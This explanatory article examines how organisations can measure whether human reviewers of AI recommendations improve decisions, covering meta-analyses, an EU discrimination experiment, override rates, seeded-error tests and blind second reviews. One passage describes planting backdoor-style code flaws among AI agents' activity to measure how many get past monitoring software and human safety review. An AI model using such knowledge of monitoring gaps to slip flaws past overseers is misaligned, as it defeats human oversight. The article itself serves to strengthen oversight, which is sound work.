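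Human-AI pairs did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone. The pairs also fell short of the better of the two on decision tasks, which involve choosing among set answers and are the closest to reviewing recommendations. Their gain on creative tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the results for creative and decision tasks was statistically significant.

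In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, as a reviewer does. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at judging when to trust it, which would explain the last two rows. Neither explanations nor confidence scores significantly affected how well the pairs performed.

The results behind the average varied enormously between experiments, and most of the tasks came from laboratories. The baseline is also slightly inflated, because the better performer in a small experiment may owe its lead partly to luck. Most of the systems were older tools that did not generate text or images. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023.

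A larger update by the same researchers doesn't support the possibility that the loss was disappearing. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, cover 420 papers, all on generative AI, that hardly overlap with the first set. Pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, pairs did worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI (*g* = −0.35, or −0.20 without eight outlying experiments).

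AI agents did the searching, selection and data extraction for the update, and the researchers checked only a sample of 30 papers at each step. The update also includes subjects such as education, programming and creative work, so the −0.35 figure is not an estimate of what happens when an official approves recommendations. Pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is a reason to try dividing the work, but the researchers warn that the finding doesn't establish cause.

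### The European Commission's experiment on discrimination

The experiment with hiring and lending professionals mentioned earlier shows how much the verdict on review depends on what researchers measure. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre reported it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024). They first had 528 people do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then trained AI models to predict from personal details how well each person did. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and the "fair" ones did not.

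Then 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with the generic AI, the fair AI or no AI. Their pay depended on how well a chosen applicant had done. The researchers told those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally, but neither very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. The researchers describe this as algorithm aversion, not automation bias. The Commission's own summary, EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), leaves out how rarely they followed either system.

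The AI's recommendations influenced the professionals only weakly, but still changed who got the job or the loan. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI, they no longer did, and with the generic AI, they discriminated against women. The fair AI did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

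The reviewers also did badly on earnings. They earned no more with an AI than without one, and most would have earned significantly more by always following it. That gain might not hold for new applicants, because the researchers did not test the models on a separate group. It also doesn't justify always following the generic AI. That AI was accurate partly because it used gender and nationality, so an employer who measured only earnings would prefer a system that discriminates.

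### What an override rate can show

An organisation cannot tell from average results in other people's experiments whether its own reviewers help. Many organisations track how often reviewers override the AI because the figure is easy to collect, but it doesn't show whether the overrides were correct. In the example at the start, the 30 overrides in 1,000 cases could all have been right or all wrong. If the rate falls from one year to the next, the AI may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped checking.

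The override rate is more useful when the AI's error rate is roughly known. If the AI is wrong in about 100 of 1,000 cases and reviewers override it 30 times, they must have missed at least about 70 errors. A low override rate can therefore reveal poor review, but even a high rate can't establish that review is good.

When a reviewer accepts a recommendation, the final decision is the same as the AI's, so only overrides can make the pair better or worse than the AI alone. Suppose independent experts judge the 30 overridden cases without knowing which answer came from the AI, and find that 20 overrides were right and 10 wrong. If each case has only two possible answers, review removed a net 10 errors. The log already records what the AI recommended, so the organisation can make this comparison without removing the reviewer. But the comparison doesn't show how many errors the reviewers could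 have caught and didn't.

### Planting errors

In a *seeded-error test*, the organisation puts recommendations it knows to be wrong into the normal queue and counts how many the reviewers reject. If a reviewer rejects 20 of 50, the estimated detection rate is 40%, with a 95% interval of about 28% to 54%.

With 80 caught out of 200, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%. Comparing two designs takes even more errors. If reviewers catch 27 of 50 with a new screen and 20 of 50 with the old one, the difference could easily be chance, and the organisation would need roughly 200 errors per screen to detect a gap that size reliably. These calculations also assume that each result is independent. If five people see ten errors each, one careless person affects ten results, so the real uncertainty is greater.

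The test must also include recommendations known to be right, to measure false alarms. Because of the low-prevalence effect described earlier, planted errors should be about as rare as real ones.

*A review test's score depends largely on which errors are planted.* Two tests of AI systems that review scientific papers illustrate this, although people may miss different errors. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and the worst 30. The seven that no system caught were all omissions, made by deleting information rather than inserting a mistake. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), most systems caught more errors as the errors became more blatant. An organisation can therefore improve its score by planting obvious errors. It should set the mix of errors in advance, based on errors its AI system has actually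 made, and report results for omissions separately.

Errors can also get through without any reviewer seeing them. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), less than 0.01% of AI agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review. The paper proposes planting flaws, such as code changes that give attackers hidden access, across all of the agents' activity and measuring the share that gets past both the monitoring software and the people. Suppose the software passes 60 of 100 planted flaws to reviewers, who recognise 40. The reviewers catch 67% of the flaws they see, but 60 of the 100 still get through.

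The same problem arises in a benefits office that reviews only the cases an AI flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates checks on American food-benefit payments. Even if reviewers corrected every real error the AI flagged, only 21 jurisdictions met the target for payment errors. When ordinary checks also covered unflagged cases, 24 met it, although reviewers corrected just 60% of the real errors the AI flagged. These numbers depend on the simulation's assumptions, but the result supports including unflagged cases in any test.

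Planting errors in live work has risks. If a reviewer approves a planted error, the software has to intercept it before it stops anyone's payments. Altering copies of closed cases is safer than changing open ones. In an emergency department, a fake case can delay a real patient. Staff should know that tests happen but not which cases are tests. They may still learn to recognise the fakes or warn each other, and if managers punish every miss, staff will learn to reject too many recommendations.

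### Second reviews, experiments and outcomes

In a *blind second review*, another person decides a random sample of cases from the raw evidence, without seeing the AI's answer or the first reviewer's. The sample must include approvals. This can reveal errors that nobody thought to plant as a test, but the second reviewer also makes mistakes. If 5% of final decisions are wrong and the second reviewer independently errs in 10% of cases, the two will disagree in 14% of yes-or-no cases, and the original decision will be wrong in only about a third of those. A third person has to settle the disagreements. The method also means that more people read private files, and the organisation must correct any mistake it finds, even an embarrassing one. Second reviewers who guess which colleague's work they are checking may be lenient.

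An organisation can test whether one feature helps by removing it at random, for example by letting half its teams see the AI's answer before making their own judgement. The teams should otherwise work the same way. Randomising by team is usually better than randomising by case, because reviewers who switch between arrangements may carry habits from one to the other, but it leaves fewer units to compare. Teams may also try harder with an arrangement they know their manager prefers. Some people may get a weaker check, which is easier to defend ethically when nobody knows which arrangement is better and a mistake can be reversed. Removing the reviewer altogether would often be illegal in Europe.

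*Outcome follow-up* means checking what happened after a decision. It uses real consequences, but the decision often prevents the relevant outcome from being observed. A bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid, and nobody can observe whether a prisoner kept in custody would have reoffended if released. Appeals reveal only the mistakes that someone had the time and knowledge to contest, and an organisation can reduce the number of appeals by making them harder. Long follow-up also requires keeping people's data for years. Still, reviewers need some outcome feedback. Professionals in the Commission's experiment complained that without it they could not judge their own performance or the AI's.

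### What to log and test

A score of 40% doesn't show why reviewers let the other 60% of errors through. Gaube and colleagues set out conditions for noticing a problem and acting on it, any of which can fail separately. The table lists what a deployer could record and test for each condition.

| What can fail | What to log | What to test |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is unavailable | Which items the reviewer could open, and when they arrived | Plant errors that only the raw evidence reveals |
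| The reviewer doesn't notice it | Which items the reviewer opened | Put the same clue in an obvious place and an obscure one |
| The reviewer misreads it | The first judgement, and the reason for the final one | Show the same evidence again without the AI's answer |
| The reviewer can't act on it | Overrides and referrals, and whether anyone reversed them | See whether a reviewer can stop a planted case in time |

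*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) treats oversight as a signal-detection problem. A deployer taking this approach would report sensitivity separately from *response bias*, the reviewer's general readiness to reject.

Langer, Baum and Schlicker extend this to unfair recommendations, but the tester must first choose a standard of fairness. For hiring, one standard could be that changing only the applicant's gender must not change the recommendation. The deployer could then plant recommendations that violate this standard and count how many the reviewers reject. It should also compare final decisions across groups to find bias that can't be seen in any single file.

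The results apply to a particular combination of people, software and working conditions. *READY or Not* (2026) proposes reporting that combination's reliability, oversight burden and running cost instead of certifying the AI alone. If the vendor replaces the model or a manager doubles the caseload, the deployer should test again.

### When the AI is better than its reviewer

The strongest case against routine review is that a person who is less accurate than the AI will mostly make its decisions worse. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people tried to detect lies with help from an AI that was right 90% of the time. They were right 76% of the time, but would have reached about 89% by always following the AI. Giving them information about its accuracy and confidence did not close the gap. If AI systems keep improving, more reviewers will be less accurate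 than the AI they review.

A reviewer who is weaker than the AI can still help if their overrides are right more often than wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people and an AI checking facts in AI-written answers. Combining their ratings according to the AI's confidence worked better than relying on either alone. This is evidence for dividing the work, but it gives little support to having a person approve everything. This method depends on the AI being unsure when it is wrong.

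Average accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose an AI makes 100 errors in 10,000 cases, of which 98 do 1 unit of damage each and two do 100 each, for a total of 298. A reviewer catches 20 of the small errors and one of the severe ones but adds 60 small errors. The number of errors rises to 139, but the damage falls to 238. This is a good reason to keep a reviewer who lowers average accuracy, but only if they do catch severe errors. If the same reviewer had also introduced one severe error, the damage would have been 338. Severe errors are too rare for a deployer to rely on those that occur naturally, so one who uses this argument should plant some among the cases under review.

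Other replies concern benefits that an accuracy score doesn't measure. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, links human oversight to accountability and empathy as well as to preventing bias. These benefits do little to justify routine approval by someone who never meets the claimant, so they mainly support a good appeal process. But people who don't know that a decision was wrong won't appeal, so appeals can't replace all other checks.

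Someone should also be responsible for the decision, but that person need not be the reviewer, especially if managers chose the system, set the caseload and ignored poor test results. The EDPS warns against using human involvement to deflect accountability for a system's decisions.

An organisation that removes its reviewers may find them hard to bring back. Gaube and colleagues point out that people lose expertise when an AI does the work, which leaves fewer people able to notice its mistakes. Routine approval may not preserve those skills either, if reviewers seldom reach their own conclusions. The Dutch regulator suggests that reviewers regularly decide some cases without the algorithm. This would give them practice and show whether the human-alone baseline is declining.
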